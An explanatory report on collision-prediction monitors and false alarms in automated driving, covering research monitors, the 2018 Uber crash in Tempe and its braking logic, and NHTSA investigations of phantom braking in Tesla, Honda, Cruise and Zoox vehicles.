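Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, built such a monitor for Apollo, Baidu's automated driving software, and tested it in the driving simulator CARLA. The monitor takes 20 sets of readings a second from the messages of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules, and combines the last five sets. It is a small neural network trained to predict a collision within the next three seconds, and each judgement takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

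They used two kinds of traffic, a highway where other cars cut in and an intersection without protected turns. For each, they ran 12 hours of simulation with random variations and kept half for validation and testing. On the validation runs they set every monitor's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5 per cent of safe frames, a frame being one set of readings. This table gives the share of dangerous frames that each monitor then caught in the test runs:

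| Monitor | Highway cut-in | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.0% | 35.0% |
| RSS | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Anomaly detector | 11.1% | 23.4% |
| EvoEye, first version | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| EvoEye after further training | 56.4% | 75.0% |

The anomaly detector learned only from runs without collisions and flagged anything unusual. EvoEye's first version beat it by 37.8 percentage points on the highway and beat time to collision by 29.8 points at the intersection. Cheng and colleagues then trained the monitor on another six hours of simulation, focusing on the kinds of traffic it had misjudged.

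The comparison puts RSS at a disadvantage because RSS identifies gaps that would be unsafe if the front car braked and isn't designed to predict a collision within three seconds. Its results were also identical with targets of 1 and 5 per cent, which suggests that changing the threshold hardly changed its behaviour. At the intersection, time to collision did better than its frame score implies. It gave a warning before all 99 collisions, but typically only 1.1 seconds before impact, compared with 2.8 seconds for EvoEye. With the brakes from the first example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 1.0 seconds' notice to stop short of a fixed obstacle, so a 1.1-second warning would be barely enough.

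In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) took their warning signal from the driving software's own calculations, without training a predictor. Their simulated car plans its path 20 times a second by solving an optimisation problem, which is to keep its speed and line as closely as possible while staying a set distance from other vehicles. For each distance limit, the solution includes a *multiplier*, which measures how much easier the task would become if that limit were relaxed slightly. Dual stress is a weighted sum of these multipliers over the next 1.1 seconds. It rises when the car is running out of ways to avoid a collision, which can happen at different distances from other vehicles.

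Six pairs of simulated cut-ins demonstrated this. Within each pair, the other car made exactly the same movement, but the neighbouring lane was open in one run and blocked in the other. Dual stress stayed at zero when the lane was open, and the alarm went off in all six runs when it was blocked.

For the main experiment, Chahine and colleagues set the thresholds on 500 random scenarios and tested them on 2,000 new ones, each with six cars crossing the vehicle's path. They compared dual stress with a set of 15 geometric detectors, which used predicted distance, time to collision and required deceleration. For both methods, they set a false-alarm limit of 10 per cent of harmless scenarios. The car crashed in 316 of the 2,000 test scenarios, and in 309 of those it could still have avoided the crash by braking after the start. Dual stress gave a usable warning in 213 of the 309 (69 per cent),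 compared with 146 (47 per cent) for the geometric detectors.

Dual stress alone caught 85 of the collisions, and the geometric detectors alone caught 18. When the researchers reran the 85 with full braking from the moment of the alarm, the car avoided 82. They had not yet tested full braking at moments without an alarm, so braking hard at almost any time might have avoided some of these collisions.

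The simulated car was a one-tenth scale model with a nominal speed of 3 metres per second, and the other cars kept a constant speed whatever it did. Dual stress also needs about a second of observation. In a separate intersection test, it gave no advance warning when the crossing car went faster than about 2 metres per second, while the geometric detectors still gave about four seconds. Delaying the sensor data by 100 milliseconds raised the number of avoidable crashes from 309 to 969.

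Both EvoEye and dual stress use information from the main driving software, so neither can warn of a truck that this software has failed to detect.

### From frames to miles

EvoEye's 5 per cent applies to frames and dual stress's 10 per cent applies to whole scenarios, so the two rates can't be compared. Neither indicates how often a car would brake unnecessarily on the road.

At ten frames a second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, that is 1,800 frames an hour, or 3,600 at EvoEye's 20 frames a second. But one braking event can span many frames. If each false alarm lasts one second, the 1,800 frames make 180 alarms an hour, or six per mile at 30 miles per hour. If each lasts five seconds, they make 36 an hour, which is still more than one per mile.

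The calculation can also start from the rate of false alarms a company will tolerate, such as one spurious braking per 10,000 miles. At 30 miles per hour and ten frames a second, driving that far takes 333 hours and produces 12 million frames. If the one false alarm lasts a second, the monitor can wrongly flag only 10 of those frames. That is less than one in a million, about 60,000 times lower than 5 per cent.

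On the highway, the first version of EvoEye flagged all 25 test runs that ended in a collision. Its precision by run was only 37.3 per cent, however, so it also flagged about 42 of the 50 runs without one. At the intersection, it flagged 98 of 99 collision runs and about 26 of 33 safe ones. Requiring three flagged frames in a row reduced the number of safe highway runs flagged only to about 39 of 50. These runs were designed to contain dangerous traffic, so ordinary driving should cause fewer alarms. Still, a monitor that flags most safe runs can catch every collision without being good at distinguishing dangerous runs from safe ones.

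The threshold also produced more false alarms than intended. Cheng and colleagues set it to flag 5 per cent of safe frames in the validation data, but the published hit rate and precision imply that it flagged about 7 per cent in the highway test. Some of these false alarms came shortly before real collisions, because the labels counted any frame more than three seconds before impact as safe, and EvoEye's first warning on the highway typically came 4.2 seconds before impact.

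Filtering a detector's output over time reduces false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) reports a test of a learned risk detector on 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, so every alarm was false. The detector alone flagged 8.29 per cent of frames, and adding a filter that ignored brief fluctuations cut this to 0.98 per cent. At ten frames a second, that would still leave about 350 flagged frames an hour, and such filters can delay the response to a real hazard.

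The unit used to count false alarms can nearly double the published rate for the same monitor and data. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) describes an alarm that predicts when drivers will switch off or override driver assistance. At one setting, it caught 176 of 308 such events and raised false alarms in 5.3 per cent of short intervals. The false-alarm rate was 10.0 per cent when counted over longer windows made up of those intervals, because one false interval makes the whole window count as false. According to the paper, neither number is a rate per hour of driving.

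A false-alarm rate per hour or mile can be compared with the accident rate the monitor is supposed to reduce. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) puts the accident rate of an average human driver in Germany at about one per 100,000 hours. At one false alarm an hour, a monitor would raise about 100,000 false alarms in the time such a driver has one accident.

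### Tests on real driving

Real collisions are too rare for researchers to collect many by driving around. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that even large studies of everyday driving record few crashes and near-crashes over millions of miles. Most tests on real driving therefore use collections of dashcam clips in which crashes are far more common than on the road.

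The dashcam company Nexar has published some of the best results. In *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier predictors raised too many false alerts partly because they reacted to accidents that didn't involve the car carrying the camera. They trained their own model on clips in which that car was in danger. For the second version, described in *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026), they enlarged the training set from 40,000 to 178,500 videos and added harmless clips that the first version had misclassified as dangerous.

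On 1,344 test clips, the false-alarm rate fell from 10.9 to 4.6 per cent. The model analyses two seconds of video at a time, and this test used one such window from each clip. At the same rate in everyday traffic, the model would raise about 83 false alarms an hour before any filtering. The real number could be much lower, since an hour on an empty highway contains fewer confusing scenes than a set of test clips, but Nexar's test can't show whether it is.

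The largest version of the new model detected 91 per cent of events before they happened, on average 1.3 seconds ahead. A car travelling at 20 metres per second has to decide to brake 1.7 seconds before it would reach a fixed obstacle, so many of these warnings would come too late to prevent a crash at that speed, though they could reduce its force. Smaller versions, built for cheaper hardware, gave slightly longer warnings, averaging 1.4 to 1.5 seconds, because they missed more of the late-developing events, and missed events don't count towards the average.

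Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Observe Before You Alert*, tested a driver-warning system that can stay silent, raise an alert or, when a scene is ambiguous, wait and change which video frames it examines next. They combined four collections of real dashcam video and scored the system's judgement once per second. It raised an alert in 88 per cent of the dangerous videos, but only 19 per cent of the seconds it flagged fell within the five seconds before an event. The published scores imply that it flagged roughly 40 per cent of the harmless seconds. A further stage reduces these judgements to fewer alerts for the driver.

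That precision is low even though 65 per cent of the test videos contained a dangerous event, and on a normal road the share of dangerous moments would be tiny. Wang and colleagues also tested the open version of Nexar's predictor, which Nexar trained on only 1,500 videos. It too caught 88 per cent of the dangerous videos, with a precision of 18 per cent.

The false-alarm rates from these tests are per second, per clip or per window. To get a rate per mile, a developer could run the monitor on ordinary drives while it is disconnected from the brakes, merge flagged frames that belong to the same alarm, and divide the number of false alarms by the miles driven.

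## The 2018 Uber crash and the one-second delay before braking

A developer whose software raises too many false alarms can make the car wait before it brakes, in case the danger disappears. Uber built such a wait into its test cars, and the crash in Tempe on 18 March 2018 is among the best-documented examples of the harm it can do. The NTSB published the car's data from the last seconds before the crash, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how Uber's software processed those data and why it did not brake.

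### From first detection to impact

Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across the road from the median on the left. She had to cross two turn lanes that were just beginning to form, then two through lanes. Uber's car was in the right-hand through lane. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software tracked her from then on but never labelled her a pedestrian.

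| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
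| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car slowed slightly towards the end because it was going to turn right at the next intersection. It was not reacting to Herzberg.

The predictions went wrong because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed and treated the object as new. A single position gives no direction or speed, so the software assumed that the object was standing still. If the label then lasted long enough for a second position, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Herzberg was walking steadily across the lanes, but the software lost the record of her movement each time it changed her label.

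If the software had not discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, it could in principle have predicted the conflict 3.9 seconds before impact by extending a straight line through them. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb at 5.6 seconds, and at 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from the kerb. She was therefore moving sideways at nearly 6 feet per second. At that speed she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in a little over two seconds and enter the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software first recorded her there. At 3.9 seconds the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped with a deceleration of about 3 metres per second squared, less than half of what Uber allowed. Real tracking data are noisier than this rough estimate, but the situation became an emergency only because the software recognised it so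 late.

Even a correct label might not have been enough. Uber's software assumed no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its training for human monitors covered jaywalkers, and the monitors told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

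At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg on the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was too far into the lane for that to work, and the software registered an emergency.

### Action suppression

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. Emergencies triggered a procedure called *action suppression*:

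1. The software withheld its planned braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the human monitor could take over. It gave the human monitor no alert.
2. If the danger remained after one second, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision.
3. If it could, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
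4. If it could not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Under these rules, a situation counted as an emergency only if braking within the limits was already too weak to prevent the collision. After another second at nearly the same speed, the car would be closer and would need to brake even harder. If a real obstacle stayed where it was, the software would therefore almost never reach the third step and brake hard. It would do so mainly when the situation had improved during the wait, for example because a pedestrian had stepped back or the software had corrected its estimate. In the most serious cases, Uber relied on the human monitor to brake.

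In Tempe, the one-second delay lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. When it ended, the danger remained and the car could no longer avoid the collision within the limits, so it sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The human monitor, who had been looking at her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Because of a short communication delay, the data don't establish whether the slowdown had begun by then. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the human monitor braked 0.7 seconds later.

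Uber used action suppression because it was concerned about false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be technically reasonable, since developers expect errors in an unfinished system. It objected to combining suppression with the fourth step, which left the car without emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable.

The worry about false alarms justifies the one-second wait better than it justifies the fourth step. By then the software had checked the hazard for a second and still classified it as real. That classification could still have been false, but the software would brake hard on equally uncertain evidence when it calculated that braking would prevent the crash. It withheld hard braking only when braking would reduce the speed of impact without preventing the crash, even though that reduction can decide whether a pedestrian survives.

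### What the missing second was worth

Removing only the one-second wait would not have made the car brake hard. The collision was already unavoidable within Uber's braking limits 1.2 seconds before impact, so the software would have gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown. The human monitor would have heard the alert a second earlier, which might have helped.

A simplified calculation, which is not the NTSB's, gives an idea of what immediate hard braking could have achieved. At 1.2 seconds the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and its recorded speeds imply that it had about 22.3 metres left. Without a jerk limit, it would have decelerated at 7 metres per second squared for the whole distance:

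$$v = \sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22.3} \approx 7.8 \text{ m/s}$$

That is an impact at 17 mph. With Uber's jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed, braking builds up gradually, and the car slows by 2.5*t*² metres per second in the first *t* seconds. It reaches the pedestrian after 1.24 seconds, before braking reaches full strength, and has slowed by only 3.8 metres per second. The table also includes the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash.

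| Braking at up to 7 m/s², starting 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Car's energy compared with the actual impact |
|---|---|---|
| Jerk limit of 5 m/s³, as in Tempe | 35 mph | 79% |
| Jerk limit of 20 m/s³, adopted later | 23 mph | 35% |
| No jerk limit | 17 mph | 20% |

The jerk limit made more difference than the one-second delay. Under the limit in force that night, braking a second earlier would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to 35 mph. Raising the limit would have reduced it by another 12 mph. Uber's concern about abrupt braking therefore both delayed the brakes and limited how quickly they could take effect.

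The road would have allowed much stronger braking. Tempe police determined that the car could decelerate there at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. If it had reached that rate instantly at 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have stopped in 20.7 metres, just short of Herzberg. Real brakes take time to reach full force, and if the deceleration had increased at 20 metres per second cubed, the car would have hit her at about 15 mph.

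These figures leave out two things that would have helped. The car was already slowing gently for its turn, and counting that would lower the 35 mph to about 31. Herzberg was also still walking. With the higher jerk limit or none, the car would have reached her path between a quarter and half a second later, and she would have walked roughly 40 to 70 centimetres further. The front-end damage was slightly towards the passenger side, which was the direction she was walking, so the car might have struck her closer to its edge or perhaps narrowly missed her. However, the calculation also assumes that the brakes respond instantly.

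### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then it had changed both how the software predicted movement and how it handled emergencies:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer waited before emergency braking. Uber had first shortened the wait and tested the effect, then removed it.
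- It braked in an emergency even if it could only reduce the severity of a crash.
- Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to Uber, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber said the software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

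If that result is right, the changes to classification and prediction would have prevented this crash before the new emergency rules were needed. But Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied in detail. The new version also included other changes, so the test can't isolate the effect of any single change.

Removing the wait could have made the car brake unnecessarily more often, but Uber told investigators that hard braking for falsely detected emergencies had not increased. Uber had changed several things at once, however, and better tracking and prediction may have prevented enough false alarms to offset any that the wait would have filtered out. The old software may therefore still have needed the wait to keep false alarms down.

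Uber was also testing under much easier conditions than in Tempe, driving at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, whereas its cars in Tempe had driven at up to 45 mph. With the new jerk limit and a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 11 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 32 metres from 45 mph. It therefore has to decide to brake about 1.0 second before it would hit something at 25 mph, and about 1.6 seconds before at 45 mph. Predicting 0.6 seconds further ahead gives the software more chances to mistake a harmless movement for a coming collision. One mile of familiar road also contains few of the unusual objects and situations that cause false alarms elsewhere. Uber's claim is therefore weak evidence about false alarms at the speed of the Tempe crash.

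### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

City Safety, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking system, could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it was off because Uber's software was driving. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to disable the system.

The two companies gave investigators technical reasons for this arrangement. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems told it to brake. Neither reason involved false alarms, which were part of Uber's explanation for the one-second wait.

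The companies had solved both problems by December 2018. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency, and the companies agreed on when each system would take priority. City Safety then stayed on while Uber's software drove.

Volvo used a simulation to estimate what City Safety would have done in Tempe. Its engineers created 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, with different speeds and crossing angles based on the video. In the simulation, City Safety detected from 50 metres away that she was on a collision course. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

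The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The first assumption is optimistic for a person in dark clothing at night, particularly as Uber's own forward camera recorded her only from about two seconds before impact. Volvo also designed City Safety to detect pedestrians and cyclists at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that 1.4 seconds before impact. City Safety could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and up to 30 mph for a cyclist, so a car braking from 43 mph would still hit her at 13 to 15 mph. That is worse than any result in the simulation, although the car's planned slowdown for the turn could explain some of the difference.

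Physical tests provide some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In earlier tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology travelled at up to 37 mph and avoided an adult pedestrian crossing its path. These tests used real sensors, although Euro NCAP's result was for a lower speed than the Uber car's in Tempe.

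Jalopnik's *Why Volvo's Auto-Braking System Might Have Kept The Self-Driving Uber Crash From...*, published when the NTSB released its preliminary findings, called it "almost certain" that Volvo's system would have lessened or prevented the crash. In its final report, the NTSB concluded more cautiously that the system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" it. Given the physical tests, a less severe impact seems likely. It is harder to tell whether the car would have missed Herzberg entirely, because in the simulation, avoiding her depended on her walking clear in time.

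### How far the case supports an independent monitor

Uber's emergency logic was part of the driving software and could not respond to Herzberg until that software placed her in the car's path, so the mistakes that prevented the car from slowing down earlier also delayed the emergency response. City Safety had its own sensors and its own way of recognising people, so the repeated relabelling of her by Uber's software would not have affected it.

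In Volvo's simulation, though, City Safety began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency. If Uber's car had started braking then under its old limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 31 mph. Most of City Safety's advantage therefore came from braking without a one-second delay, and harder and more abruptly than Uber allowed. Uber could have gained much of this benefit by changing its own braking rules. The independent system mattered because Uber hadn't changed them, and because it could protect against mistakes in Uber's design as well as in its perception.

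The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing its capabilities removed a layer of protection and made testing on public roads riskier. It also found that Uber's emergency braking was less capable than Volvo's in some respects. Sumwalt repeated the conclusion to the Senate in November 2019.

That conclusion is about a prototype. The NTSB reasoned that developers should expect an unfinished system to fail and should therefore have other protections in place. It added that the effect of removing one layer of protection, in a prototype or a finished product, depends on how well the remaining layers can detect and respond to a hazard. A mature automated driving system that reliably recognised pedestrians four seconds ahead would need a backup less often, but the Tempe crash can't show how often, or whether a separate monitor would catch the rarer mistakes that such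 a system still made.

The evidence from Tempe also provides little information about false alarms. Volvo's simulation and the physical tests all involved a real person or a dummy in the car's path, so they measured whether City Safety would catch the hazard. They couldn't measure how often it would brake unnecessarily during thousands of miles of automated driving, or how often those stops would cause a rear-end crash. Uber's statement about hard braking covered the months when City Safety was running, but only at low speed, and Uber gave no separate figure for City Safety.

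The NTSB (2019) sent six recommendations to NHTSA, the state of Arizona, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators and Uber in December 2019. None was specifically for an independent braking system. The closest was that Arizona require developers to submit a plan with measures to prevent crashes or make them less severe. A developer could include a separate monitor in such a plan, but could also propose other measures.

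## What investigations of spurious braking found

Unlike the tests that followed the Tempe crash, NHTSA's defect investigations provide evidence about cars that brake for nothing.

### Tesla's phantom braking

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE22-002, into Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites 354 complaints from the previous nine months. Owners reported that their cars braked suddenly at highway speed while adaptive cruise control or other driver assistance was on, often several times in one drive.

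NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, more than four years later. According to its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the investigation had come to cover 695,000 cars. The agency had received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla's own data contained 25,731 incidents. NHTSA identified no collisions and listed no injuries. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with nothing ahead of it in the lane. Many complaints described sunny weather and shadows on a fast road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

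That range includes very different events. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is gentle braking, at about 1.5 metres per second squared. Losing 20 mph in one second requires a deceleration of 8.9 metres per second squared, which is close to the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road.

The braking came from cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), not from automatic emergency braking (AEB), so the case is evidence about driver assistance and only indirectly about safety monitors. In these cars, AEB sounds and displays a warning when it intervenes. NHTSA does not seem to have assumed from the start that AEB was uninvolved, since its *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) still included AEB where relevant and asked Tesla whether it had activated in each incident.

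Tesla's removal of radar may have contributed to the spurious braking. NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This would fit the complaints about shadows, which can look like obstacles in camera images but produce no radar echo. But NHTSA didn't claim that removing radar caused the braking, and it published no comparison of otherwise similar cars with and without radar.

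Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closing date. The updates may have solved most of the problem without bringing radar back, although some owners may have stopped reporting the braking. The closing document has no data on whether the updated cars missed more real hazards, which would be expected if Tesla had reduced false alarms only by raising a threshold.

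NHTSA closed the case because it saw "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

### Why the driver behind usually had enough room

NHTSA reasoned that the braking had not shortened the distance to the following car enough to cause a collision. A simple example shows why this is plausible. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) when the first brakes for nothing. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes in exactly the same way. Both cars lose the same speed, but the second loses it 1.5 seconds later, so:

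gap lost = speed lost × reaction time

| Speed the first car loses | Gap lost | Shortest following time that avoids a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 6.7 m | 0.2 seconds |
| 20 mph | 13.4 m | 0.45 seconds |
| 67 mph (a full stop) | 45 m | 1.5 seconds |

A driver one second behind has a gap of 30 metres. That is plenty if the car ahead slows by 20 mph, but if it stops completely, the second driver has to brake harder than the first to avoid hitting it. If the second driver is inattentive and takes three seconds to react, a 20 mph slowdown shortens the gap by 27 metres.

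Heavy trucks need more room because they brake less strongly. If the first car brakes from the same speed at 7 metres per second squared and a truck behind it can manage only 4, the truck needs a gap of about 93 metres, or just over three seconds, to avoid a collision.

Motorcyclists may be gaining on the car as they overtake or ride between lanes. A rider going 5 metres per second faster than the car loses another 7.5 metres of the gap in the 1.5 seconds before the rider brakes. Riders also have no bodywork to protect them, so even a slow collision can injure them.

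Spurious braking can also hurt people inside the car, even if no other vehicle hits it. An unbelted passenger keeps moving forward as the car slows. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the passenger slides half a metre, they could hit the seat in front at up to about 6 mph. A passenger in a robotaxi may not be watching the road and so may have little chance to brace.

### False alarms from automatic emergency braking

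Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is closer to a safety monitor than cruise control is. In October 2021, Tesla sent early-access users of Full Self-Driving (FSD) a software update that accidentally made AEB brake for no reason. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), for recall 21V-846, covers 11,728 vehicles running the update.

The update could interrupt communication between two computer chips when the car woke from a standby mode in which one chip slept. The neural networks that processed video on that chip then ran irregularly and could register a negative velocity for other vehicles.

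This could trigger the brakes by shortening the calculated time to collision. Suppose a Tesla is following a car 40 metres ahead and both are travelling at 20 metres per second. The closing speed is zero, so there is no collision to predict. If the software wrongly measures the other car's velocity as minus 5 metres per second, the closing speed becomes 25 and the time to collision 1.6 seconds. An AEB could reasonably brake then, although the driver would see the car ahead keeping a steady distance.

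Tesla released the update late on a Saturday, and customers began reporting false warnings and braking the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it restored older software or switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking (AEB). It found the cause that evening and began sending out a fix on Monday. Tesla received 39 customer reports that might be related to the fault and knew of no crashes or injuries. Some cars had no AEB until they received the fix, so Tesla temporarily accepted the risk of missed hazards to stop the false alarms.

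Honda's case is larger and its causes are less clear. According to Carrier Management, NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 into about 1.7 million vehicles with Honda's AEB, the Collision Mitigation Braking System. In April 2024 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and added later model years. TFLcar's *NHTSA Expands Probe Into Honda Phantom Braking Issue Affecting 3 Million Cars* gives the new total as 2,997,604 Accords and CR-Vs. By then NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints from owners. Those complaints and Honda's reports described 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that might relate to the braking.

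A second engineering analysis covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) counts 475 vehicles with relevant reports, three of which allege a crash. It gives the number of reports alleging injury as three in its table but two in its text.

In both cases Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the AEB and its limitations. Many owners complained that dealers either couldn't reproduce the braking or called it normal. These accounts may be compatible, because an AEB that brakes spuriously for a steel plate in the road may still be working as designed.

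Data stored in the car could help settle such disputes. American Honda's response to the investigation shows that NHTSA asked for the car's speed before and after each braking event, the strength and duration of the braking, and the system that commanded it. The agency also asked about nearby features such as overpasses and construction plates, and about any limit on false alarms in Honda's requirements. Honda's answers are largely confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of the events had a real cause.

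Honda has since acknowledged a software problem in some of these cars. On 24 July, Blank (2026) told dealers in *Product Update* that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration. This makes customer misunderstanding less likely to be the general explanation. American Honda's *Product Update* (2026) limits the new software to certain Accords from 2018 to 2020 and CR-Vs from 2017 to 2019, which excludes most of the model years that NHTSA added in 2024. Honda announced the software as a product update, not a recall. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome for either engineering analysis.

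Owners complained about Tesla's braking far more often than about Honda's, but only Honda's investigations include alleged crashes:

| Investigation | Complaints to NHTSA per 1,000 vehicles | Alleged crashes per 100,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 1.7 | 0 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the Teslas had crashed at the same rate as the Accord and CR-V, they would have had about 11 crashes. One possible explanation for the difference is that Honda's AEB slowed the car more than Tesla's cruise control did, which would leave the driver behind less room. But NHTSA has not published how much speed the Hondas typically lost, and it has not confirmed that spurious braking caused the crashes.

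### Cruise and Zoox vehicles hit from behind

NHTSA began investigating Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), NHTSA noted that in each collision the Cruise car had braked hard in response to someone approaching quickly from behind. All three cars had a human monitor in the driver's seat. Transport Topics' *NHTSA to Investigate GM’s Cruise Robotaxi for Braking Issues* reported two injuries related to hard braking, including a serious injury to a cyclist in March 2022.

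Cruise gave three possible causes for the unexpected braking:

- The software wrongly predicted the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind.
- The sensors became less precise because the other road user was so near.
- The software reacted wrongly to a perceived risk ahead.

The first two faults are especially dangerous because the presence of someone close behind the car triggered them, whereas a car that brakes at random will often have nobody close behind it. Even a low rate of false alarms per mile can therefore pose a substantial risk if the alarms tend to occur when braking is most dangerous.

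NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) covers 1,194 Cruise vehicles and 7,632 hard-braking events. The agency determined that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist. That is one crash for every 763 events, but it isn't the risk of a crash per spurious braking, because NHTSA selected the events by measures such as deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. If one event in twenty was needless and all ten crashes followed needless braking, the risk would be one in 38.

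Cruise told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers did. Even if that is right, the frequency of braking doesn't show how dangerous it is. When a human brakes hard for a visible reason, such as a queue of stopped cars, the driver behind can often see it too and prepare, but has no such warning when a car brakes for something that isn't there.

Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related to the fault. It disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion but filed a recall in August 2024, at the agency's request, to resolve the case. It had already updated the software during 2023 and during the pause in operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA accepted data showing that hard braking had become less frequent. Cruise has since closed, so the correction will not get a long-term test. ABC News' *NHTSA closes preliminary investigation into General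 Motors' Cruise robotaxis* cites NHTSA's statement that no version of Cruise's driving software remains on public roads.

The investigation of Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, gives more detail about individual crashes. Zoox describes two crashes from April 2024, both involving converted test cars with a human monitor on board. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the Zoox car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside its path. Four days later, in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car and crossed from the left to the right side of the car's lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcyclist hit the car.

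NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) records minor injuries in both crashes, which happened in daylight. The cyclist in Las Vegas was real, so the software's mistake was overestimating the danger. Claims Journal (2025) reports that a bicyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk triggered this fault.

By the time the case closed, NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) had found that Zoox's fleet of 258 vehicles contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox argued that the two faults were not safety defects because the situations were unlikely and the harm was minor, but it still filed a recall in March 2025 for software it had already replaced. It reported that neither fault had recurred since April 2024 or ever occurred in its driverless robotaxis.

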